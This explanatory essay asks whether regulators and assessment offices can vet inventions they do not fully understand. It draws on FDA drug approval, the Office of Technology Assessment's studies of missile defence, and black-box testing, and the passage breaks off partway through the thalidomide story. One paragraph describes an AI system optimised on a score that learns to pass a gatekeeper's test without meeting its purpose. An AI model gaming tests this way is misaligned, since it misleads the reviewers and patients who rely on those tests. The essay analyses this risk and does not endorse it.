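# Can human institutions vet inventions they did not design and cannot fully understand?

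## What it means to vet an invention one did not design

Vetting an invention means examining it to decide whether, and on what terms, people should use it. Gatekeepers are the bodies that do this, including drug regulators, product certifiers, patent offices, parliamentary advisory offices, and others whose approval, advice or refusal affects whether an invention comes into use. They nearly always start out knowing far less about an invention than the people who made it. AI adds to this difficulty. An AI-generated invention is a design, substance, method or proof whose main idea came from an AI system, and in some cases no human, including its owner, fully understands it.

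Institutions have faced a milder form of this problem for a long time, and medicine offers an everyday example.

### An approved drug that nobody can explain

Lithium is a long-established treatment for bipolar disorder. Its December 2018 label, approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes the sentence "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." The label also reports the results of trials in young patients. Researchers randomly assigned 81 patients aged 7 to 17 who were having manic or mixed episodes to receive lithium or a placebo. After eight weeks, the lithium group had improved by about 5.5 points more than the placebo group on the Young Mania Rating Scale, a standard measure of severity (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 10.5). The researchers then switched 14 of 31 patients who were stable on lithium to a placebo. Over 28 weeks, 11 of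 those 14 dropped out, compared with 7 of the 17 who stayed on lithium.

These trials are small, and the lower end of that interval is close to no effect. But they don't depend on any theory of what lithium does in the brain. Doctors don't need such a theory to manage the drug's risks either. Toxic blood levels of lithium are close to the useful ones, so doctors must measure the level regularly and monitor the kidneys and thyroid.

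Lithium is one of many approved drugs whose mechanism is not known. In *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013) reviewed the labels of 902 medicines that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012. They classed the mechanism as known for 67.6% of the new drugs and 85.2% of the biologics, which are medicines derived from living things. The share ranged from 19.8% for nervous system drugs to 92.9% for infection drugs. These figures may be too high. Jack Scannell, who studies drug discovery, told the Timmerman Report, a biotechnology newsletter, that people confuse "neat stories about targets" with how drugs actually work. Some drugs that chemists aimed at a single enzyme turned out to block many, which may be why they work.

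### Three kinds of knowledge

People who say they "understand" an invention can mean different things. They may have the design expertise to make it, know why it works, or know how it behaves, including what it does, to whom, at what dose or load, and when it fails. Lithium shows that people can have some of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Making the tablet is routine chemistry, and doctors know the drug's behaviour well enough to prescribe it by blood level, but why it steadies mood is not understood.

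A gatekeeper can often vet an invention without design expertise, and drug makers' own record suggests why. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), citing the FDA, reports that about 70% of drugs move on from the first phase of human trials, 33% from the second and 25% to 30% from the third. Together, these rates leave six or seven of every hundred candidates. Some of the others are dropped for commercial reasons, but the firms that designed these molecules had the expertise, usually had a theory of why the drug should work, and still learned from testing that they were mostly wrong about what it would do in patients.

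Knowledge of behaviour covers only the conditions someone has tried. Modafinil, sold as Provigil, keeps people with narcolepsy awake by a mechanism that is also unknown. According to its FDA label, researchers had evaluated its safety in over 3,500 patients. In trials on children, 13 of 1,585 developed a rash bad enough to end the treatment, against none of 380 on placebo, and the drug is not approved for children. Angioedema, a dangerous swelling, did not appear in the modafinil trials but was reported after release. This is unsurprising, because if a drug harms one user in 10,000, the chance that a group of 3,500 contains no victim is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,500, or about 70%.

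Testing a drug is very likely to expose common dangers, but not rare ones. This is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm after approval, a practice described in the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that society can live with drugs it does not understand because testing would very likely have exposed any hidden danger.

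In principle, an explanation should help, since a sound theory of why something works lets people predict what it will do in untested conditions. Araujo and colleagues warn that ignorance of mechanism could lead to safety problems. But when they looked at drugs withdrawn for safety reasons, they found no significant difference in how often the mechanism was known. They published no figures for that comparison, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that a stated mechanism makes a drug safe.

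### What each gatekeeper decides

Gatekeepers do not all answer the same question, and much confusion comes from taking one body's answer for another's.

An advisory office studies what effects a technology would have if people used it widely. The US Congress created one in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment, to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, but gave it no power to forbid anything. *Assessing Technology for Policy Makers* (Kellman, 1974) explains that the office sent its studies to the congressional committees that had asked for them.

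A licensing agency can vet an invention that it did not design and does not fully understand. It decides whether a particular product is safe and effective enough for a stated use, and the maker may not lawfully sell the product until the agency agrees. FDA's *Unapproved Drugs* explains that US law now requires new drugs to meet both standards. FDA's *What are unapproved drugs and why are they on the market?* dates the safety requirement to 1938 and the effectiveness requirement to 1962, so for 24 years a drug could pass if it was safe but did nothing.

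Product certifiers check whether a kettle, a lift or an aircraft part meets a published standard. Their verdict can be no better than that standard, because a product can meet every requirement and still hurt someone if the drafters overlooked a hazard.

Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, non-obvious and useful, the test that outsiders most often misread. A patent lets its owner exclude others for a time. It does not certify that the invention is safe, and a refused applicant may use the invention anyway. The patent office still counts as a gatekeeper, because exclusive rights affect whether anyone will pay to develop an invention. *AI-Generated Inventions*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, reports that before 1980 the US government kept title to most inventions it had funded and licensed them only non-exclusively. Companies took licences on fewer than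 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25% to 30% where the government had let companies keep the title.

The last group is independent evaluators, such as a consumer group with a crash-test rig, a university laboratory, or a mathematician who checks someone else's proof. They usually ask whether the maker's claim is true. They have no legal power, so their influence depends on how much people trust them.

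### Information asymmetry and the two errors

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a dealing knows much more than the other. Kellman describes how Congress experienced it around 1970, in disputes over new technologies such as the supersonic airliner. Supporters of these programmes generally had access to more expertise than objectors, and members of Congress had to judge technical debates without the knowledge to do so. A maker also knows things that general expertise would not give a reviewer, such as which prototypes failed, which trials it stopped early, and where it would look first for a fault.

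Doctors and patients who praise an unapproved drug may be sincere, but the FDA does not rely on their accounts because it has found that individual experience can mislead. Some patients would have recovered without the drug. The FDA asks instead for trials with a comparison group, which protect against honest error as well as salesmanship.

A gatekeeper can approve an invention it should have stopped (a false approval) or stop one it should have approved (a false rejection). A false rejection attracts much less blame because its victims stay ill for lack of a treatment they never heard of, whereas the victims of a false approval can be identified and sometimes have lawyers. This gives a cautious official a reason to prefer false rejections, although the gatekeeper's sources of funding and staff can push the other way. The FDA does weigh the loss to patients before it acts against an unapproved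 drug, and it tolerates some unapproved drugs for serious conditions when no approved one exists.

Suppose a gatekeeper reviews 1,000 inventions, 100 of them harmful, and judges both harmful and good ones correctly 90% of the time. It stops 90 harmful inventions and lets 10 through. It also passes 810 good ones and blocks 90, so half of its 180 rejections are mistakes. Making the rules stricter or laxer only trades one kind of error for the other; the gatekeeper needs better evidence to reduce both. If 10,000 inventions arrive in the same proportions, 100 harmful ones get through even if the gatekeeper is just as accurate.

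### When vetting is meaningful

An institution can hold hearings, issue certificates and employ hundreds of people without protecting anyone. Vetting is meaningful only if it meets four conditions:

1. The verdicts separate good inventions from bad ones better than chance.
2. The verdicts do not depend on the maker's word alone.
3. The verdicts come in time.
4. The verdicts have consequences.

Vetting inventions better than chance means that a good invention is more likely to be approved than a bad one. Strictness is not evidence of this, because an office that refused 95 of every 100 applications by drawing lots would be strict but useless. "Better than chance" is a deliberately low bar, and how far a gatekeeper needs to exceed it depends on how serious a mistake would be.

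A gatekeeper can avoid relying on the maker's word without repeating all the maker's work. US law puts the burden of proof on drug manufacturers, who commonly run the trials of their own products. The results are more than mere assertion because of how the trials work. Random assignment stops the firm from choosing healthier patients for its own drug, and listing a trial in a public register, as was done with the lithium trial, makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

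The 1962 law shows the risk of vetting too late. It required a review of the effectiveness of every drug that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and by then patients had been taking some of them for two decades. Vetting must also have consequences, and one critic whom Kellman quotes called the Office of Technology Assessment "an empty vessel", wholly dependent on the good intentions of powerful members of Congress. That is a fair worry about any advisory body, but advice can meet this condition if the people who receive it act on it.

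### What AI changes

AI invention has so far gone furthest in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof fills more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and Alpöge released it as code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, which included two independent verifiers. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations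 of fluid motion, in September. On 4 December OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in the study of shapes. Lean accepted the main theorem, which supplies one counterexample, but the accompanying papers assert that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Medicine is well behind. AIAIAI.FYI reports that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. A decision on the nearest candidate, zasocitinib, was due in early 2027, though people dispute how much of its discovery was AI's.

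The most obvious change for gatekeepers is the volume of inventions to review. *AI-Generated Inventions* distinguishes the cost of inventing something from the cost of bringing it to market, which for medicines includes safety and efficacy tests on people. AI can push the cost of inventing towards zero without making those tests any cheaper. The queue then grows, but nothing in the process adds to the gatekeeper's review capacity, meaning the people, time, access, equipment, money and legal power it has for making decisions. In mathematics, Terence Tao already predicts the end of an "era of proof scarcity" (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026).

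Speed is a separate problem, because even a single invention can take less time to produce than to review. Before the full proof, Claude had raised the proven share of zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied and validated the result. Axios reported that the run took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents, while Anthropic notes that evaluating a new proof by traditional means can take years. Formal checking can shorten that wait, but a phase 3 drug trial has no comparable shortcut and takes one to four years, however quickly the molecule was found.

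Unfamiliar designs are also harder to vet because reviewers rely heavily on experience with similar things. Sometimes even expertise in the method is not enough. One of OpenAI's two routes to the Poincaré result uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) wrote that this route had no Lean proof yet, adding half-jokingly, "so maybe it is nonsense!", and invited readers to set their own AIs to work on one.

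The last change may be the hardest to deal with. Developers often train or steer an AI system by scoring its output, and the system gets better at whatever raises the score. If the score resembles the gatekeeper's test, the system may learn, without any intent to deceive, to satisfy the test instead of the purpose behind it. The Young Mania Rating Scale, for instance, counts restlessness and rapid speech, so a search for molecules that lower the score might well turn up a heavy sedative. Human makers also design to the test, but they try far fewer candidates, and a search through millions is much more likely to find one that passes for the wrong reason.

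## How advisory assessment offices judged technologies

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as an advisory body in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. By then the OTA had produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in response to a long-standing complaint about an imbalance of expertise. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a programme. OTA's founding law forbade it to run laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities, so its permanent staff of about 140 had to judge weapons, power grids and medical technology from other people's evidence.

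### One study from request to report

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored weapons, many of them based in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. The Pentagon had the same group of more than 50 scientists and engineers assess whether this was feasible and plan the research, according to the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984).

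Two congressional committees asked OTA for a study of their own. OTA could not begin a full assessment without approval from its board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. The board approved the study on 22 March 1984. Michael Warner (1984) criticized OTA in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He reported that board meetings averaged less than an hour and that the board usually approved proposals by acclamation. OTA's staff and the legislators' aides had done the bargaining beforehand.

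OTA then assembled an advisory panel of 21 people, including executives of Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, scientists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, and former defence secretary Robert McNamara. Such panels usually met three times to criticise the work. They had no veto, and OTA alone was responsible for the text.

Outside contractors did much of OTA's research. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that contractors wrote whole reports in the early years, but the permanent staff took over the writing because Congress found these reports too technical. The staff also went to government agencies for information. The CIA memo *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* records a two-hour briefing on Soviet missile defences and beam weapons, including what American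 intelligence did not know about them. If an agency refused to help, Blair says, members of OTA's board could press it to cooperate, and many of them chaired committees with subpoena power.

As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might comment on a draft. The project team decided which comments to accept, but it had to list the main criticisms and its replies in a memo that went to the director and then to the board. According to Warner, a study usually took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average. This study took about 18 months from the board's approval.

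The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) set out four arguments for the Strategic Defense Initiative and four against it, described several research programmes that Congress could fund, and recommended none of them. OTA staff meant the report to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. According to Blair, OTA had made recommendations in its first assessment but never again.

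Despite that restraint, OTA found that assured survival of the US population "appears impossible to achieve" if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. It also thought defensive technology was unlikely to outpace offensive technology. A legislator could accept both findings and still vote for SDI, perhaps to protect missile silos or to keep up with Soviet research. In a later study for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove objected that this style of assessment hid the value judgments in choosing what to compare. His objection has merit, though a list of options at least shows readers what the staff chose.

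### How outsiders judged weapons they could not build

Before the full study began, OTA commissioned a shorter paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), from Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter had full access to classified material, but most of the weapons had not been built, so there was little to inspect. He argued instead from general properties that any version of the weapons would share.

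The best example is the time available to shoot at a missile. A missile is easiest to destroy while its rocket is burning, because it is hot, fragile and still carrying all its warheads. The American MX missile burned for about three minutes and burned out at 200 km. The Soviet SS-18 burned for five minutes and burned out at 300 to 400 km. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that engineers could build a missile about the size of the MX that finished burning in less than a minute, at 80 to 90 km, if they gave up a quarter of its payload. Some beam weapons cannot penetrate the atmosphere at that height. The Soviets could therefore take away most of the firing time of any laser the Americans built, and Carter could estimate how much payload they would have to give up to do it.

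Making this argument requires physics and some knowledge of rockets, but no expertise in designing lasers. It doesn't completely refute SDI. A later Heritage paper, *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), replied that a missile releasing its cargo so low would lose the benefit of light decoys, because air drag would separate them from the real warheads. Carter had already acknowledged part of this problem, saying that releasing warheads and decoys accurately would take another 10 to 15 seconds above 90 km, where the missile was exposed. Both sides accepted that there was a tradeoff but disagreed about how much the Soviets would lose by it.

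For the 1985 report, OTA's staff devised a hypothetical defence system with five levels of ambition and asked what each would require. At the upper levels, designers would need sensors that worked amid nuclear explosions, orbiting power supplies of ten megawatts or more, and computers that could track perhaps hundreds of thousands of objects. The staff used the system to make vague promises specific enough to examine, and did not predict that anyone would build it.

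An assessment office without laboratories has to rely on other people's measurements. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cited a successful 1984 interception test as evidence that a ground-launched rocket could home in on an object in space under favourable conditions. In 1993 four unnamed former officials alleged that Pentagon staff had rigged a crucial 1984 test and misled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the records the following year and concluded that a deception plan had existed but had not affected the test result. OTA could not have established this from the Pentagon's published results.

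### The Pentagon's request to withdraw the 1984 paper

Carter's paper went through far fewer checks than a full assessment. It cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 the director could spend without asking the board, and background papers did not need the board's approval. Senator Larry Pressler released it on 24 April 1984. The next day OTA's director, John Gibbons, read long passages from it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The verdict, as Warner quotes it, was that the prospect of a successful defence using beams was too remote to be "the basis of public expectation or national policy". Carter had assessed near-perfect protection of cities separately from humbler goals, such as saving some missile silos. He thought the answer for those goals depended heavily on one's view of nuclear strategy.

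On 4 June William Taft, the deputy defence secretary, asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired general Glenn Kent and the former Pentagon official William Perry. All three commended the paper, and OTA did not withdraw it.

Warner complained that the reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes. A better objection would have been that Carter's acknowledgements thank Kent for helping with his research, so at least one of the three reviewers was not fully independent. Warner also reported that three groups of experts had documented the paper's technical failings, but he described none of the errors, so the charge is hard to assess from his account.

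Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger. Journalists and politicians mistook one contractor's work for OTA's official judgment, and Gibbons had encouraged this. Carter had also taken part in a forum on space weapons with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned against SDI. An Army office had looked at the draft and warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other agencies, but neither the SDI office nor the Department of Energy cleared it before publication. Warner wanted the board to approve every publication, panel members to be able to publish dissents, and agencies to have their comments printed as appendices. The last two reforms would have let readers see the disagreement. He also wanted panels to have a veto, which would have let any well-represented interest suppress a finding.

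OTA became more careful. By October 1984 it was asking for official review of individual paragraphs in a related study. The CIA's *Letter to Michael B. Callaham (Sanitized)* (1984) shows that CIA reviewers wanted one sentence classified as secret. The panel for the 1985 report included both Carter and Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had co-signed one of the attacks on Carter's paper. Warner still counted four opponents of SDI for every sympathiser.

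### Software that no one could test in real conditions

Congress then ordered a further study, which was to cover whether the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was feasible. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered a classified version in August 1987 and spent months negotiating over what the public could read. The Pentagon withheld the last three chapters, on countermeasures and the system's ability to survive attack, from the public. OTA's public version, *SDI* (1988), still lists those chapters' contents and gives their main conclusions.

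Software mattered because people would have had almost no time to intervene. Even in the system's first phase, computers would have had to coordinate hundreds of satellites and assign weapons to targets. OTA examined whether anyone could trust those computers.

Programmers cannot test every case, even for simple programs. The computer scientist John Shore considered a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Counting positive and negative numbers, there are about 4 × 10^16 possible pairs, and testing them all at one per second would take 1.3 billion years. Testers therefore have to choose a sample, which is informative only if it resembles real use.

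A missile shield would be used for real only in a nuclear war. Engineers tested Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence, by firing one or two missiles at a time at a test version of the system. They could not stage an attack by thousands of warheads in which nuclear explosions disturbed the sensors and Soviet commanders used tricks they had kept secret. A simulator would not solve the problem, because engineers normally validate simulators by comparing their predictions with real events, and there would be no real attack to compare them with.

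Large programs become dependable mostly through years of use and repair. Engineers who worked on AT&T's telephone switches told Congress that, despite rigorous tests, new software went into the network with about one error per thousand lines. When it failed, they could reroute calls while they fixed it. A missile shield would probably be used in only one battle, so there would be little chance to make its software dependable through use and repair.

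Spare copies of software do not help much either. A mechanic can replace a worn-out part with an identical one, but an identical copy of a faulty program will fail in the same way under the same conditions. Different backup programs create other problems. On an early attempt to launch the space shuttle, the backup program could not synchronise with the four primary computers, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

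Finally, the Soviet Union would partly control how often the software had to change, because each new countermeasure could force a revision. Each revision would require new tests, and programmers repairing an old system eventually introduce more errors than they remove.

To judge how far SDI was from anything people already trusted, OTA's staff compared it with Safeguard and the telephone network:

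| Feature of dependable systems | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long use, including rough use | Yes | No | No |
| Predictable environment | Yes | No | No |
| Low cost of a failure | Yes | No | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Disciplined development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

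OTA concluded that there was a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure, meaning a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, in the first real battle. It did not estimate that probability numerically because it knew of no sound way to calculate it.

SDI officials answered that the military had fielded other systems, such as the Minuteman missile, without complete testing. OTA's staff accepted that neither superpower had tested its nuclear missiles in war. They also recorded a good argument for deploying a shield that might not work. The Soviets could not be certain that it would fail, and that uncertainty might be enough to deter them. This argument supports a modest first phase better than it supports Reagan's larger aim, since a country that gave up most of its missiles would need to know that its shield worked.

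OTA's summary defined a "significant probability" of failure as one "large enough to take seriously", but published accounts soon misstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail. Gibbons and the head of the SDI office then wrote a joint letter to the press explaining that "significant probability" did not mean likelihood. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* erred in the other direction and called the chances of failure "remote". OTA could have prevented some of this confusion by giving even a rough range, labelled as a judgment.

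### What hindsight can and cannot settle

The United States never deployed the three-phase shield that OTA studied. That bears out OTA's caution about the timetable, since it had called deployment of a first phase between 1995 and 2000 "very optimistic", but it does not show that the software would have failed. Governments abandon weapons for many reasons, including cost and the disappearance of the enemy, and the attack the shield was meant to stop never came. OTA's staff foresaw this difficulty, pointing out that a shield that deterred an attack would never face a real test, and that nobody would then need one. Blair and the former congressman Rush Holt have both since said that OTA was right about SDI, but they are relying on the technical argument, as readers in 1988 had to.

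OTA's projections ran to 2015 and assumed a Soviet opponent throughout, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, before the first phase could have begun. Few people predicted that, and OTA had said it was making no intelligence judgment about Soviet intentions. Still, its case depended heavily on an adversary with the money and skill to devise countermeasures. The same equipment would have had an easier task against a small attack from a poorer country, and a study that considered several possible adversaries would have been more useful in the 1990s.

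Events later answered some of the questions OTA studied. In the 1980s it examined whether the electricity industry could open to competition. Many utilities were telling Congress that the system would collapse. OTA found that it would not if the change was made carefully. Much of the industry later moved to competition, and the grid survived. Blair counts this among the office's successes, though he ran its energy programme and so is not a neutral witness.

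However, the question covered only whether power lines could carry electricity from competing sellers, which is an engineering matter. How those sellers behave depends on market rules, and in 2000 and 2001 traders exploited California's rules to drive up prices during a shortage that brought blackouts. A legislator who heard only that competition was technically workable would have learned little about that danger.

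### How often technology forecasts come true

Single cases cannot show how accurate an assessment office is. The predictions in the missile-defence studies are hard to score because few include both a probability and a date, as formal forecasting tests require. Health services provide better figures because some run early-warning systems that identify new drugs and devices likely to greatly affect patients or budgets.

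*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the main UK system as if it were a medical test, comparing its predictions with experts' opinions, three to five years later, of how much each technology had mattered. The system flagged 71% of the important technologies (its sensitivity) and correctly dismissed 73% of the unimportant ones (its specificity). Only about 14% of the technologies it flagged turned out to be important (its positive predictive value), but 98% of those it dismissed were unimportant (its negative predictive value).

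These figures are consistent if important technologies are rare. Call the share of important technologies p. The positive predictive value is the number of true alarms divided by all alarms:

0.14 = 0.71p / [0.71p + 0.27(1 − p)]

Solving this gives p ≈ 0.058, so about 58 of every 1,000 new technologies would be important. The system would flag 41 of them and miss 17. It would also flag 27% of the 942 unimportant ones, which is 254 false alarms. Only 41 of its 295 alarms would be true. Most would be false because unimportant technologies outnumber important ones by about 16 to one, so flagging even 27% of them produces more alarms than flagging every important one would.

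The 0.98 is only a modest improvement, because someone who dismissed every technology without looking would have been right 94% of the time. The system still beat chance, since an alarm raised the probability that a technology was important from about 6% to 14%. To make half its alarms true while catching just as many important technologies, it would have had to cut its false-alarm rate from 27% to about 4%.

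Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Six false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable if officials respond by commissioning a short study, but that is far too many if they respond by banning the technology. The measurement is also imperfect, because the later experts could be wrong and because a useful warning can look false in hindsight. If hospitals respond to a warning by controlling how they adopt a device, the device will have less impact than predicted.

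ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates medical technology, has also reviewed its own past forecasts. Its findings deserve less weight than an outsider's because a forecaster grading its own work can decide which predictions to count and how generously to read the vague ones.

### Why Congress closed the office

In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped OTA's funding. Many people blame the missile-defence studies, though Blair does not think they were the main cause. Congress went on funding OTA for seven years after the last of those studies, and its budget peaked in cash terms in 1995. Still, Senator Jesse Helms had called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, and suspicion of bias later helped to keep the office closed.

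The official reason for closing OTA was duplication. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other congressional agencies could do the same work. But by Warner's count, OTA had been completing 15 to 20 full reports a year in the 1980s. The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over part of the role and produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

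Critics also said that OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that its reports often came well after Congress had decided. The complaint was fair, since a study could take 18 months or more, but Blair says that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had the same problem.

Blair attributes OTA's closure to a lack of supporters. The office mainly served committee leaders, and the 1994 election replaced many of them and about a third of the membership. The newcomers had campaigned to shrink government and had little idea what OTA did. It took only about 1% of the legislative branch's budget, but closing it let them say that they had abolished an entire agency. Blair's account explains the timing better than the others do. It also points to a weakness in OTA's design that other advisory bodies could share. The board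 protected the office from one party's control but left its funding dependent on the support of a small group of senior legislators.

### What GAO and European parliaments do now

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office just by funding it. The House included $6 million for this in its 2020 spending bill, but the final act provided no money.

GAO now does most of the work comparable to OTA's. It began in 2002 with a pilot study of biometric border checks, for which it consulted 35 outside experts. In 2019 it set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans to grow to 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The office publishes full assessments, often with policy options, and two-page briefings for legislators. Blair thinks GAO has not reproduced OTA's peer review or its use of outside advisers, and that it would be easier to start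 again.

European parliaments have organized technology assessment in different ways. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mainly produces short, peer-reviewed briefings. The German Bundestag contracts its assessments to a unit run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In France, a joint office of 18 deputies and 18 senators leads the inquiries itself, with advice from scientists. In the European Parliament, a panel of members commissions studies from outside researchers. Denmark's Board of Technology was known for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own conclusions. It lost its state funding around 2012 and continued as an independent foundation.

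## Testing what an invention does without knowing how it works

Unlike OTA, a gatekeeper with a laboratory and access to an invention can simply try it and see what happens. This is a black-box test, which measures what an invention does without using any knowledge of how it works. It has five steps:

1. Choose a property that matters and that someone can measure.
2. Set the threshold for success before seeing any results.
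3. Run the invention under controlled conditions, so that nothing else could produce the result.
4. Compare the measurement with the threshold, allowing for error.
5. Decide.

The last two steps are usually easy if the tester has done the first three well. In the 1980s, an American patent dispute depended largely on whether a government laboratory had measured the right thing.

### Joseph Newman's energy machine

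In 1980 Joseph Newman, an inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent on a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. He attributed the extra energy to "gyroscopic" particles inside matter, which nobody else had observed. The patent office rejected the application because such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, and Newman sued.

Newman's case went well at first. The court asked William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents, to study the evidence, and he sided with Newman, according to the appeal ruling *In re Newman*. The 1989 appeal opinion in *Newman v. Quigg* describes several test reports, from universities and elsewhere, that showed more electricity coming out than the batteries put in. It also describes an opposing affidavit from a man at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, who thought this "impossible". Schuyler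 called the evidence for Newman "overwhelming". That was a reasonable reading of the file, since the patent office had a good theory but no measurements of its own.

In October 1985 the court ordered Newman to give the Bureau a working model. He appealed, lost, and delivered one in early 1986. It had a rotating magnet, a very large coil of fine wire, a pack of 116 nine-volt batteries, and a rotating switch that connected and disconnected the batteries 24 times per turn. *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986) describes how the Bureau tested it. The Bureau measured the device's efficiency, meaning output power divided by input power, against a threshold of 100%, which came from Newman's own claim.

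The engineers spent most of their effort controlling the test conditions. The current came in sharp pulses that many ordinary meters would have measured inaccurately, so they measured both input and output with at least two instruments. To find the input power, they multiplied the batteries' voltage by the current and averaged the result. To find the output power, they connected a resistor across the coil and calculated the power it absorbed. In one check, 7.7 watts went in and 4.2 came out, an efficiency of 55%. They also fed a known signal through the whole setup, and the instruments agreed to within 1%. Sparks kept burning the tape on the switch, and the machine worked best with fresh tape, so the engineers replaced it often.

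The Bureau made 77 measurements and found efficiencies from 27% to 77%. After correction for known errors, the highest figure was 67%, plus or minus six percentage points. The engineers did not have to decide whether gyroscopic particles exist, and Newman blocked their request to take the machine apart. They needed a great deal of expertise in measuring electricity, but none in design.

At the trial Newman's side argued that the Bureau had missed the machine's most important output, bursts of high-frequency current that the engineers had filtered out and that might have been recharging the batteries. His witnesses said they had seen run-down batteries revive after powering a Newman motor. The engineers had found that the power above 8,000 hertz was less than 3% of the power below it, and that the net flow ran from the batteries to the machine. This partly answered the argument, but they did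 not measure battery life, so they never tested the witnesses' claim. An ordinary explanation is that a battery too weak for a heavy load can often supply a small current for hours, and it recovers somewhat when rested.

The trial judge in *Newman v. Quigg*, Jackson (1988), had little sympathy for the objection. The Bureau's team leader had asked Newman where to measure the output, and Newman's lawyer had advised him not to answer. The Bureau also showed Newman the test plan in advance, and he did not object to it. He had insisted on a right to watch the tests but attended none of them. A written agreement between both sides on what to measure, and where, would have prevented most of this argument, and a gatekeeper can require one before testing.

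### How Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide

The randomised drug trial is also a black-box test. Researchers don't need a theory of how the drug works to choose an outcome, such as the mania score in the lithium trials, and decide beforehand how large a difference between the groups they would need to see before ruling out luck.

In September 1960 the FDA received an application from the American company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. The application contained no such evidence. The FDA assigned it to Frances Kelsey, the newest medical reviewer, because her supervisors expected it to be easy. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, most of them "more testimonials than scientific studies". Her husband, a pharmacologist, called one section "meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to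 UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

Under the law at the time, a drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and an animal-studies reviewer, each found gaps in the application. They listed the gaps for Merrell, which sent more material that was still incomplete. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. She also reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of exposure might put a fetus at risk, and she asked what was known about its use in pregnancy.

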